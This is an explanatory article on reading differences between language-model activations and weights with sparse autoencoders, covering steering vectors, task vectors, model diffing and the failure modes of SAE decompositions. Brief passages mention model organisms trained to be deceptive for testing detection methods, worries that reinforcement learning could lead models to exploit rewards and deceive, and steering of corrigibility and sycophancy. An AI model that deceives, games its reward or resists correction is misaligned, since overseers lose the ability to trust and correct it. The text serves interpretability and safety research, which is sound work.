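# Interpreting Differences Between Model States with Tools Built for the States

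## What is a difference between model states, and why try to read one?

A difference between model states is the result of subtracting one internal state of a large language model from another. A state is the vector of numbers the model computes at some point while processing a text or, in a wider sense, the stored numbers (weights) that determine how it processes any text. Researchers study these differences to find out what separates two situations, such as a model refusing a request and the same model complying with one, or a model before and after further training. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Most tools in that field were developed to study single states and do not automatically work on differences.

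### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write each layer as two additions. An attention module collects information from other tokens and adds its output to the token's vector h. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately, then adds its own output:

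h′ = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer 20 equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all attention modules and MLPs up to that point. This running sum is called the residual stream. A state in the narrow sense is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token.

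The additive structure is a reason to expect subtraction to be useful. Many concepts seem to correspond to fixed directions in the residual stream. Adding a direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the activation's projection onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. If an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, subtracting one activation from another cancels whatever the two share. Barez and colleagues regard this "linear representation hypothesis" as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also list counterexamples, including concepts that occupy several interacting subspaces, so a difference may not separate into individual changed concepts.

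A model's activations change with every text, but its weights, which are the entries of the matrices inside the attention modules and MLPs, stay the same once training ends. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of general text. They then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to make it hold conversations or specialise in some domain. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the change consists of 175 billion numbers.

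Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each original weight matrix W0 and trained only a correction to it, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. For an input x the corrected layer computes

h = W0 x + BAx

The number of columns in B is the rank r of the correction. For any input, the correction can change the output only along r independent directions. In GPT-3, where the vectors have 12,288 entries, a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while a correction of rank 4 needs fewer than 100,000. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, which cut the file stored for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On some tasks a rank of one or two was enough. LoRA is also convenient for studying what fine-tuning did, because the product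 BA is already the weight difference and no subtraction is needed.

### Four kinds of difference

The differences that researchers try to interpret vary in what they compare and in what the comparison holds constant:

| Kind | What minus what | What stays fixed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation mean | Average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set | Model, layer and choice of token; ideally all of the prompt except the trait of interest | Steering a running model; detecting the trait |
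| In-context task vector | Strictly, no subtraction: an activation from a prompt with worked examples goes into a run without them | Model, layer and task | Making the model do the task without examples |
| Activation difference between two models | Fine-tuned model's activation minus base model's activation | Text, layer and token | Finding out what fine-tuning changed |
| Weight difference (weight-space task vector) | Fine-tuned weights minus base weights | Architecture; no text is involved | Adding, removing or combining skills; studying fine-tuning |

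Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a typical contrastive activation mean in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They appended the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour under study to one copy of each question, and the letter of the opposite answer to another copy. They took the difference between the residual-stream activations at the two letters and averaged it over all the questions. The wording of each question is the same in both copies, so its direct contribution largely cancels.

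Researchers call such a mean a steering vector when they add it to a running model. In a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had much less effect on the same kind of test. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 with no intervention, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Even a large effect doesn't show what a vector contains, since one vector can act on several concepts at once, so people want to decompose steering vectors.

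Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will answer "Yellow", having picked up the task from two examples. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether a single activation, the task vector, carries the task. They ran the examples with a dummy query ("Plum") instead of "Corn", so that the activation could not contain anything about corn. They then copied the activation at the last arrow in an intermediate layer and pasted it over the corresponding activation in a prompt with only "Corn →". Across 18 tasks, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the pasted vector, their accuracy was only 10–20%.

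The pasted vector is strictly a state, not a difference, but it belongs here because of how people use it. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a common variant in which researchers average the arrow activations over many prompts and add the average to the activations of a prompt without examples, as they would add a steering vector. People also judge the vector's success by comparison. Under the definition in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the vector must bring the model close to its performance with examples and above its performance without them.

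For two models the subtraction is simpler. The researcher runs both on the same text and, at each layer and token, subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's: δ = h_ft − h_base. The text can be unrelated to the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran both models on 10,000 samples of general text and averaged δ across samples at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. Averaging keeps the shifts that fine-tuning causes on all texts and cancels those that depend on the particular text.

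Computing a weight difference doesn't require running the models on any text. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and treated the result, τ, as one long vector. They then scaled τ and added it to a model's weights: θ_new = θ + λτ, where θ is any set of weights with the same architecture and λ is a number tuned on held-out data. To remove a behaviour, they made λ negative. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting τ from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss in general text prediction. This method doesn't require understanding τ, and researchers who want to interpret it usually go back to the individual weight matrices.

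The name "task vector" therefore has two meanings. Ilharco and colleagues coined it for differences between weights, and Hendel and colleagues reused it for activations, acknowledging in a footnote that they were overloading the term. Both meanings are still in use. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) defines a task vector as a difference between weights, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) extracts one from hidden states. The closely related "function vectors" and "in-context vectors" are also activations. For GPT-3, a weight-space task vector would have 175 billion entries and an in-context task vector 12,288. A tool that takes activations as input can at least accept an in-context task vector, but not a weight-space one.

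### Why study the change and not the whole model?

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a model between two versions, usually before and after fine-tuning. One reason to study these changes is that fine-tuning often introduces problems. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give sycophancy as an example. They also worry that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by a reward signal) on tasks that take many steps could encourage models to exploit the reward signal and act deceptively.

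Ordinary testing may miss such changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that when a new behaviour is subtle and depends on context, detecting it means searching for rare contexts that nobody may have thought of. Reading the fine-tuning data can also hint at what a model learned, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) notes that these datasets are often unpublished or too large to work with directly. An outsider may therefore have only the two sets of weights to work from.

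The other reason to study a difference is that it may be easier to explain than the whole model. Minder and colleagues expect this because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope. This is plausible but not established. The success of LoRA supports it, because a change of very low rank is often enough to teach a model a new task. Several studies also suggest that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the base model already had, though Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. But a change that is small in these ways can still be spread over every layer, or matter only on a handful of inputs.

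To find out whether a diffing method works, researchers need to test it on models whose differences they already know. They therefore deliberately train a model to have a particular unusual behaviour and call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists study in the lab. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the practice to mouse studies, in which scientists create an example of a disease in the lab and then try to understand it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the proposal that set out this research programme, says one use is to test techniques for catching deception on models known to be deceptive.

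The 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* include models with implanted false facts about baking cakes, models that give hints about a secret word, and a model that came to like cats after training on sequences of numbers. Others learned to give bad medical or financial advice, which made them behave badly more generally. Methods are easy to score on such models because a grader can compare their answers with the true training objective. But according to the same study, training on one narrow subject may leave unusually clear marks in the activations, so success on model organisms could overstate how well a method would do on an ordinary chat model.

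### Sparse autoencoders, and the trouble with differences

The tool that researchers most often try on a difference is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It answers a problem with reading activations directly: a model seems to represent many more concepts than its vectors have entries, so a single entry takes part in representing many unrelated things. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder and decoder are

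f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f is a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one latent, which consists of a direction and a rule for how strongly it is active. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of x with one row of W_enc and adds the latent's bias from b_enc. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. With a bias of −3, a dot product of 5 gives the latent a strength of 2, while a dot product of 2 gives −1, so the latent stays off. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its strength, then adds the results and a constant vector b_dec to get x_hat, an approximation of x.

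Nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should find. In the standard version, training uses activations from a large body of text and minimises the squared error between x and x_hat plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Designers usually also fix the length of each decoder column at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries of f and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f.

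A trained SAE does not label the directions it finds. To interpret a latent, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what the passages share, such as "words of praise". This description is a guess until it passes at least one of two tests. It should predict where the latent is active on new text, and strengthening or suppressing the latent should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the description.

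Labels can mislead even on ordinary activations. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has absorbed part of its direction. They also report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents.

A tool fitted to model states may mislead when applied to a difference between them, which is not itself a state. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this for SAEs in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Subtraction removes components that all activations share, but the encoder's biases still correct for them. A difference may also need to record that a concept became weaker, which an SAE cannot represent with a negative strength because its strengths are non-negative. The SAE will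 still return a list of active latents with plausible labels, so the output doesn't reveal that the input was unsuitable. Some researchers therefore train dictionaries for the comparison itself, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once.

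## When can a difference be written in a basis learned from the states?

An SAE's dictionary contains more directions than an activation has entries, and those directions normally span the whole space. Any vector, including a difference between two states, therefore equals some weighted sum of them. The sum is useful only if it is short and corresponds to what actually changed. For such a sum to exist, one dictionary has to fit both states, and the coefficients have to be allowed to be negative. The change also has to involve few enough latents that only one decomposition fits it, and the SAE's errors on the two states have to nearly cancel.

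### What subtraction cancels and what it leaves

Write an activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus whatever the reconstruction misses:

x = b + D f + e

Here b and D are the decoder's b_dec and W_dec, f is the list of strengths, and e is the error. If one SAE describes both states, their difference is

x1 − x2 = D(f1 − f2) + (e1 − e2)

The constant b cancels. The equation holds for any SAE, however bad, because e includes everything the latents miss. A latent that is stronger in the second state has a negative entry in f1 − f2, so the coefficients can be positive or negative even though f1 and f2 contain no negative numbers.

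There are two ways to look for these coefficients. The first, encode then subtract, runs the SAE on each state and takes f1 − f2. Mayne and colleagues proposed this for steering vectors because the encoder then receives only ordinary activations. The second, subtract then encode, runs the encoder on x1 − x2.

The equation applies to differences between activations. The formula for a single x applies to an in-context task vector copied whole from one prompt. Weight differences need other methods.

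For two models, each model may have its own dictionary. Mark the fine-tuned model's quantities with a prime, and pair each column of D′ with the column of D that stands for the same concept. The difference on one token is then

x′ − x = D(f′ − f) + (D′ − D)f′ + (b′ − b) + (e′ − e)

The term D(f′ − f) is a change in use, where the directions stay the same but the latents are active at different strengths. The term (D′ − D)f′ is a change in direction, where the fine-tuned model represents a concept along a new line. The term b′ − b is a change in offset, which shifts every token by the same amount. The split between use and direction is partly a convention, since one could equally write the first two terms as D′(f′ − f) + (D′ − D)f. This moves the product (D′ − D)(f′ − f), which is small if both factors are small, from the direction term to the use term.

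Separately trained dictionaries can make these terms large even when nothing has changed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs several times on the same activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M, varying only the random seed. They matched the latents of each pair of runs as well as they could, then compared which were active on the same input. With a standard SAE, which keeps the k strongest latents, only about 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both. Suppose someone used two such SAEs to compare the model with itself. The true difference is zero, so the terms on the right must add up to zero. The change in use would still look large, and the other terms would cancel it.

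Using one dictionary for both models avoids this problem and removes the terms D′ − D and b′ − b from the equation. But if fine-tuning did change directions or offsets, those changes end up in the coefficients, where they look like changes in use, or in the error.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take activations with two entries and an SAE with three latents, whose directions are

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1), d3 = (−0.8, 0.6)

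All three have length one. The rows of the encoder equal these directions, the decoder has no constant, and the only encoder bias is −0.6 on d3.

| Vector given to the SAE | Strength of d1 | Strength of d2 | Strength of d3 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| State (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Difference (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | (−0.16, 0.12) |

The SAE reconstructs both states exactly. For (0, 1), the dot product with d3 is 0.6, and the bias brings it down to zero. Going from (1, 1) to (0, 1) only switches off d1. Encoding both states and then subtracting gives (0, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 0) = (−1, 0, 0), which is −1 on d1.

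If we instead subtract the states and then encode the difference, (−1, 0), the only active latent is d3, which was off in both states. The difference's dot product with d1 is −1, which the encoder turns into zero. Its dot product with d3 is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 after the bias. The reconstruction misses 72% of the difference's squared length.

Rescaling the difference or dropping the bias would not help. Multiplying the difference by five raises d3 to 3.4 and leaves d1 at zero. Without the bias, d3 is 0.8. Reversing the order of subtraction gives (1, 0), which activates only d1, at exactly 1. The encoder therefore handles an increase in d1 correctly but a decrease wrongly, so a test on increases alone would not reveal the fault.

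Encoding each state and then subtracting can also fail if the two states come from models that use different directions. Suppose the base model represents a concept along d1, and fine-tuning rotates that direction to 0.8 d1 + 0.6 d2. If the concept is active at strength 1 in both models, the base model's SAE encodes the base state as 1 on d1, and the fine-tuned state as 0.8 on d1 and 0.6 on d2. Subtracting the base encoding from the fine-tuned one gives −0.2 on d1 and +0.6 on d2. A single concept changed direction, but the result looks as if one concept weakened slightly and another appeared. The SAE reconstructs both states with zero error, so reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem.

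### Signs do not make the answer unique

Once coefficients can be negative, −1 on d1 becomes a possible description of (−1, 0). So do others, such as

−d1 = 1.25 d3 − 0.75 d2

The right-hand side is (−1, 0.75) − (0, 0.75), which is (−1, 0) again. Infinitely many combinations give this result, because three directions in a plane leave one degree of freedom.

Differences are harder to decompose uniquely than states, partly because their coefficients can be negative. If coefficients must be non-negative, the only decomposition of (1, 0) in this dictionary is 1 on d1, because any amount of d2 or d3 would add an upward component that nothing could cancel. If negative coefficients are allowed, 0.75 d2 − 1.25 d3 works as well. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that, for certain random matrices of zeros and ones, a sparse enough non-negative code is, with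 overwhelming probability, the only non-negative code that produces its vector. SAE dictionaries are not random binary matrices, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but non-negativity can help for the same reason.

Nelson and colleagues point out that SAEs restricted to non-negative strengths often learn both a direction d and another close to −d. This does little harm on states, where one latent can represent "more" and the other "less". But in a difference with signed coefficients, a fall in d and a rise in −d are almost the same vector. Nelson and colleagues also tested an SAE that allows negative strengths and keeps the k largest in absolute value. On Pythia-160M, this raised the overlap in active latents between training runs from 40% to 63% but made reconstruction slightly worse. On a vision model, the overlap barely changed, from 51.9% to 52.4%.

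### When the sparsest answer is the only one

The natural way to choose among the possible decompositions is to take the one with the fewest latents. In the example that works: −d1 uses one latent and its rival uses two. A classical theorem says when the sparsest answer is guaranteed to be unique. Let μ, the coherence of the dictionary, be the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. A decomposition with k non-zero coefficients is the unique sparsest one if

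k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The result goes back to David Donoho and Michael Elad in 2003, and *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof. Suppose two different codes f and g produce the same vector. Then D(f − g) = 0, so the directions that appear in f − g are linearly dependent. Let s be the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions in the dictionary. At least s entries of f − g must be non-zero, so f and g together have at least s non-zero entries. If f has fewer than s/2, then g has more than s/2. The coherence μ gives a lower bound on s of 1 + 1/μ, because directions that are all close to perpendicular can't be linearly dependent unless there are many of them.

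In the toy dictionary μ is 0.8, the absolute cosine between d1 and d3, so the bound is 1.125 and the guarantee covers only changes in a single latent. Recovery can fail when two latents change. Suppose the state goes from (1, 0.25) to (0, 1). The SAE encodes both states exactly without using d3, and the true change is −1 on d1 and +0.75 on d2. But the difference is (−1, 0.75), which equals 1.25 d3. A solver that allows negative coefficients and finds the sparsest solution would return only d3, with zero error, even though d3 was off in both states.

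Real dictionaries do badly on this test. Mayne and colleagues found two latents with a cosine of −0.82 in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. That pair alone lowers the bound to 1.11. Barez and colleagues think high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models, because the concepts these models represent are correlated. They describe attempts to reduce it by fine-tuning the language model together with its SAE while pushing the SAE's directions closer to perpendicular. This makes the codes more nearly unique, but it also changes the model one wanted to explain.

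Even an ideal dictionary would not satisfy the bound at the usual sizes. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower limit of √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))) on the coherence of m directions in n dimensions. For a dictionary with four times as many latents as Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, this limit is about 0.018, so the guarantee holds for at most 28 active latents. SAEs of that size commonly use 64 latents per token, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the states themselves, and differences are usually less sparse than states.

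### Why differences are less sparse than they look

If two codes have k active latents each and none in common, their difference has 2k non-zero entries, so two states with 64 active latents each can differ in as many as 128. A shared latent drops out of the difference only if its strength is exactly equal in both states. Otherwise it stays, though its coefficient may be small.

Similar prompts can have quite different codes, so much of the difference between them may not cancel. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a ..." and added up to five adjectives before each noun. Typically 20–60% of the noun's latents switched off, and the share grew with each adjective. This is more than one would expect, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and adding "yellow" should mostly just turn on a few more latents. The pattern was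 similar across SAE types and in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

These figures count a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one, so the difference could still have only a few large entries. But a list of the latents that turned on or off between two prompts will be long even for a small edit. SAEs that always keep exactly k latents make this worse, as Bolik and colleagues note, because a new latent can turn on only if another turns off. A latent can therefore turn off even though nothing about its concept changed.

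Averaging adds more non-zero entries, because a latent appears in a contrastive activation mean if its strength differs in even one pair of prompts, unless the differences across pairs cancel exactly. With hundreds of pairs, the mean can involve thousands of latents. Averaging also shrinks changes specific to single prompts, so the mean of a good contrast may have a few large coefficients and many tiny ones. That is sparse enough for practical purposes, but it doesn't meet a theorem's condition on the number of non-zero entries.

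### The guarantee is sufficient, not necessary

A decomposition that fails the bound can still be correct and unique. Coherence depends on the single worst pair of directions in the dictionary, and most changes will not involve that pair. The version of the theorem based on s allows many more latents. Bruckstein and colleagues note that for a random dictionary s is almost surely n + 1, which guarantees uniqueness for up to n/2 latents. In 2,304 dimensions that would be 1,152, far more than the 128 in a difference between two states. But computing s for a learned dictionary requires searching through combinations of columns, which is infeasible at this size.

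Experiments also suggest that recovery fades gradually beyond the bound. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) trained an SAE to recover a ground-truth dictionary of ten wave patterns that could occur at different positions. The coherence between patterns was 0.31, which put the bound at about 2.1 active coefficients. Below the bound, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82–0.94 to the true ones. At about five active coefficients, the similarity was still 0.56, compared with 0.33 before training. The SAE had to learn the dictionary, which is harder than using a known one.

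A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes exact equality. Real activations have an error term, so a rival decomposition only needs to come close. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a condition that also limits near-misses. They take the latents active in either of two observed codes and require that, for any coefficients z on those latents,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with δ small. In words, the vector has to be about as long as the list of coefficients that produced it. The toy dictionary violates this for d1 and d3, which point in nearly opposite directions. Adding 0.5 to both of their coefficients changes the vector by a squared length of only 0.1, although the squared change in the coefficients is 0.5. An error of that size could hide the change completely.

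Only latents active in at least one of the two states can appear in f1 − f2. If the condition holds for these latents and we know which they are, the difference determines their coefficients up to a small error. Encoding the two states identifies them. With only the difference vector, we don't know which latents are involved, so we also have to rule out every other difference between two codes. That requires the condition to hold for the latents of up to four codes at once.

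Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some fraction of the inputs. Two people using the same dictionary could therefore disagree about which directions changed.

A difference can be easier to decompose than the states it came from when only a limited set of concepts can change. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions of a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Each description involves five concepts, but only three differ, and the other two cancel in the subtraction. A model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, which makes it impossible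 to recover all of them from a state. But the coefficients of a difference are unique if the concepts that ever vary within a pair number no more than the dimensions and their directions are independent.

To learn the directions as well, Joshi and colleagues need data in which, for any two concepts, some pairs change one but not the other. A single steering vector can't provide that variety. Their result also assumes that the model represents concepts linearly and that the learned code is as sparse as the true changes. It supports restricting the dictionary to things that could plausibly have changed more strongly than it supports searching a full SAE dictionary with tens of thousands of latents.

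Even if the answer is unique, the encoder has to be able to find it. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a single-layer encoder can't recover every sparse code if latents outnumber dimensions. This is a worst-case result, and such an encoder can still succeed on most inputs. But in synthetic tests in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAEs scored only 0.2–0.5 on recovery, where 1 is perfect, while methods that solve for each code separately were nearly perfect once there were enough dimensions. Replacing only the SAE's encoder with a better solver did not close the gap, because the directions the SAE had learned were wrong. Encoding both states and then subtracting works in the toy example because the dictionary and both codes are right, but the subtraction doesn't correct errors in any of them.

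### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose two states each have squared length 1, and the SAE leaves 20% of each unexplained, so each error has squared length 0.2. If the difference between the states has squared length 0.1, how much of it can the SAE explain?

If the two errors have correlation ρ, the squared length of their difference is

‖e1 − e2‖² = 0.2 + 0.2 − 2ρ(0.2) = 0.4(1 − ρ)

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the error change is 0.4, four times as large as the difference the SAE is supposed to explain. At a correlation of 0.75, the error change is as large as the difference, and at 0.95 the error change falls to 0.02, or 20% of the difference. Mayne and colleagues raised this concern about encode then subtract, which needs two SAE reconstructions for every difference.

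The value 0.95 has a simple meaning. Two vectors of length 1 whose difference has squared length 0.1 have a cosine of 0.95. In general, for states of equal length and errors of equal length,

unexplained share of the difference = unexplained share of a state × (1 − ρ)/(1 − c)

where c is the cosine between the states. The SAE explains the difference as well as it explains the states if its errors are as similar to each other as the states are. If they are less similar, subtraction magnifies the error, and the closer the states, the stronger the effect. This is awkward, because carefully matched prompts and lightly fine-tuned models produce very close states.

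There is reason to expect some correlation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict an SAE's error vector from the activation with a linear map. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Write the error as e = Bx + r, where r is the unpredictable remainder. Then

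e1 − e2 = B(x1 − x2) + (r1 − r2)

The linear part of the error shrinks with the difference, but the remainder may not. Suppose half of the error in the example is linear, and B acts on the difference about as strongly as on the states. The linear part then contributes about 0.01 to the error change. If the remainders are independent, they contribute 0.2, which is twice the whole difference. With a linear error of this size, the error change is small compared with the difference only if the remainders are also similar to each other. Anyone with both states can compare ‖e1 − e2‖² with ‖x1 − x2‖² before interpreting any latents.

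The published quality of an SAE is a poor guide to its unexplained share. Some activations contain a few enormous values, which put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across their models, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If two states have the same amount of the dominant component, subtracting them cancels it, and the difference lies entirely in the part that the SAE reconstructs less well. The 20% in the example is therefore a realistic starting point even for an SAE that explains almost all of the total variance.

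Averaging over pairs of prompts reduces errors, although it also makes the difference less sparse. If the error changes are independent across pairs and average to zero, the squared length of their mean is inversely proportional to the number of pairs. Over 100 pairs, 0.4 becomes 0.004, while a change common to all the pairs keeps its squared length of 0.1. Systematic errors don't average out. For example, if the dictionary has no latent for the concept that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, that concept is missing from the reconstruction of every pair and therefore from the mean.

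### Three senses of "valid"

Calling a decomposition of a difference valid can mean that it reconstructs the vector, has the same causal effect, or identifies the features that really changed. A perfect reconstruction has the same effect because adding equal vectors to a model gives equal results. Otherwise, meeting one of these criteria doesn't guarantee meeting another.

An approximate reconstruction may leave out a small component that the model's behaviour depends on. It may also have a large error in directions that later layers ignore. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in a small Gemma 3 model, on three behaviours, including copying text. The SAEs' reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly the effects of features predicted behaviour when the features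 were combined. This study looked at states, but there's no obvious reason reconstruction would be a better guide to causal effect for differences.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs of matching size. Three common types explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. Another type recovered nearly all of them, but only in one version of the test. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the variant with the lowest reconstruction error also had the active latents that agreed least between training runs.

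Causal tests can also mislead about names. The descriptions −d1 and 1.25 d3 − 0.75 d2 are the same vector, so no experiment that adds the whole vector to a model can distinguish them. Testing the latents one at a time can mislead too. Removing −0.75 d2 from the second description, which is the wrong one, leaves (−1, 0.75), which has an upward component that the real difference never had. The model's output may well change, and d2 will look important. Delisle and Tan found this kind of cancellation in real SAEs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another training run. Much of the damage seems to come from disturbing the balance between latents that jointly reconstruct the dominant direction.

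A claim about which features changed therefore needs evidence from the states. If a decomposition gives a latent a nonzero coefficient, the latent's strength should differ between the states in the direction of the coefficient's sign. The toy example fails this check because d3 is off in both states. The check depends on the encoder being accurate for each state, and it can't detect a concept that has moved to a new direction. It is easy to run for a steering vector, because whoever computed the vector already had the states.

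## Why does a sparse autoencoder misread a contrastive activation mean?

As a formula, the steering vector that Panickssery and colleagues compute by contrastive activation addition is

v = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

Here x is one of N questions, y₊ and y₋ are the letters of the answers that do and don't show the behaviour, and a(x, y) is the activation at letter y. The letters A and B have different activations whatever the question, so researchers randomise which letter goes with which answer and rely on averaging to cancel the difference.

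In experiments from November 2024, Mayne and colleagues built such a vector for corrigibility in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used 290 pairs of prompts to build the vector and 50 to test it. In one question, they tell the model that it will be less helpful to users on the free tier and ask whether it consents. They worked at layer 14, where adding the vector had the largest effect on the model's answers to the test questions.

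They then ran the vector through an SAE from the public collection described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). This SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 173 are active on an average token. It uses JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold.

### The biases outweigh the vector

The steering vector is much shorter than the activations on which the SAE was trained. The encoder's biases don't shrink with the input, so they largely decide which latents are active. To show this, Mayne and colleagues gave the SAE a vector of zeros. Any latent that turns on for this input does so because of its bias alone. The strongest latents were nearly the same as for the corrigibility vector, and vectors for six other behaviours gave similar results. These are the strengths of three latents for the zero vector and four of the steering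 vectors:

| Latent | Zero vector | Corrigibility | Sycophancy | Refusal | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.06 | 95.04 | 90.90 | 101.77 | 81.73 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.34 | 36.69 | 41.35 | 32.63 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 18.89 | 19.32 | 14.12 | 21.84 |

Latents 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all seven behaviours. This ranking reflects the SAE's biases, so the latents' labels do not explain what corrigibility consists of.

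Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that the decomposition reflects only the bias is slightly too strong. The third latent on the corrigibility list, 12695, has a strength of 22.64. It is not among the zero vector's top five latents, the weakest of which has a strength of 10.74, so the steering vector itself must contribute at least 11.9. But one can't distinguish 12695 from the others using the list of active latents alone, without also running the zero vector through the autoencoder.

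### Scaling the vector up does not help

If the vector is too short, scaling it up to the length of an ordinary activation does not fix the misreading, because the vector also lacks something that all ordinary activations have.

Write an activation as x = m + u, where m is a component common to all activations and u is the part that varies with the text. For a latent with encoder row w and bias β, the value before JumpReLU is

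w·x + β = (w·m + β) + w·u

During training, the bias settles near −w·m, so the bracket is close to zero and the latent responds to u. Activations on random text have a large negative component along latent 4888, and its bias of about 86 offsets this. (The bias should equal the latent's strength on the zero vector, 89.06. Mayne and colleagues give it as 86.20 and don't explain the gap.)

m cancels out of a steering vector, so the value becomes w·v + β. Scaling the vector by c gives c(w·v) + β. The bias still offsets m even though m is gone, and no value of c restores m.

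In the table, the corrigibility vector adds 95.04 − 89.06 = 5.98 to latent 4888, so scaling the vector by ten would raise the latent to about 149. The hallucination vector subtracts 7.33, so the same scaling would lower the latent to about 16, and a slightly larger factor would turn it off. Whether the strongest latent on the list stays active therefore depends on an arbitrary scale and the sign of a small dot product. At very large scales the biases stop mattering, but the SAE still cannot give a latent a negative strength.

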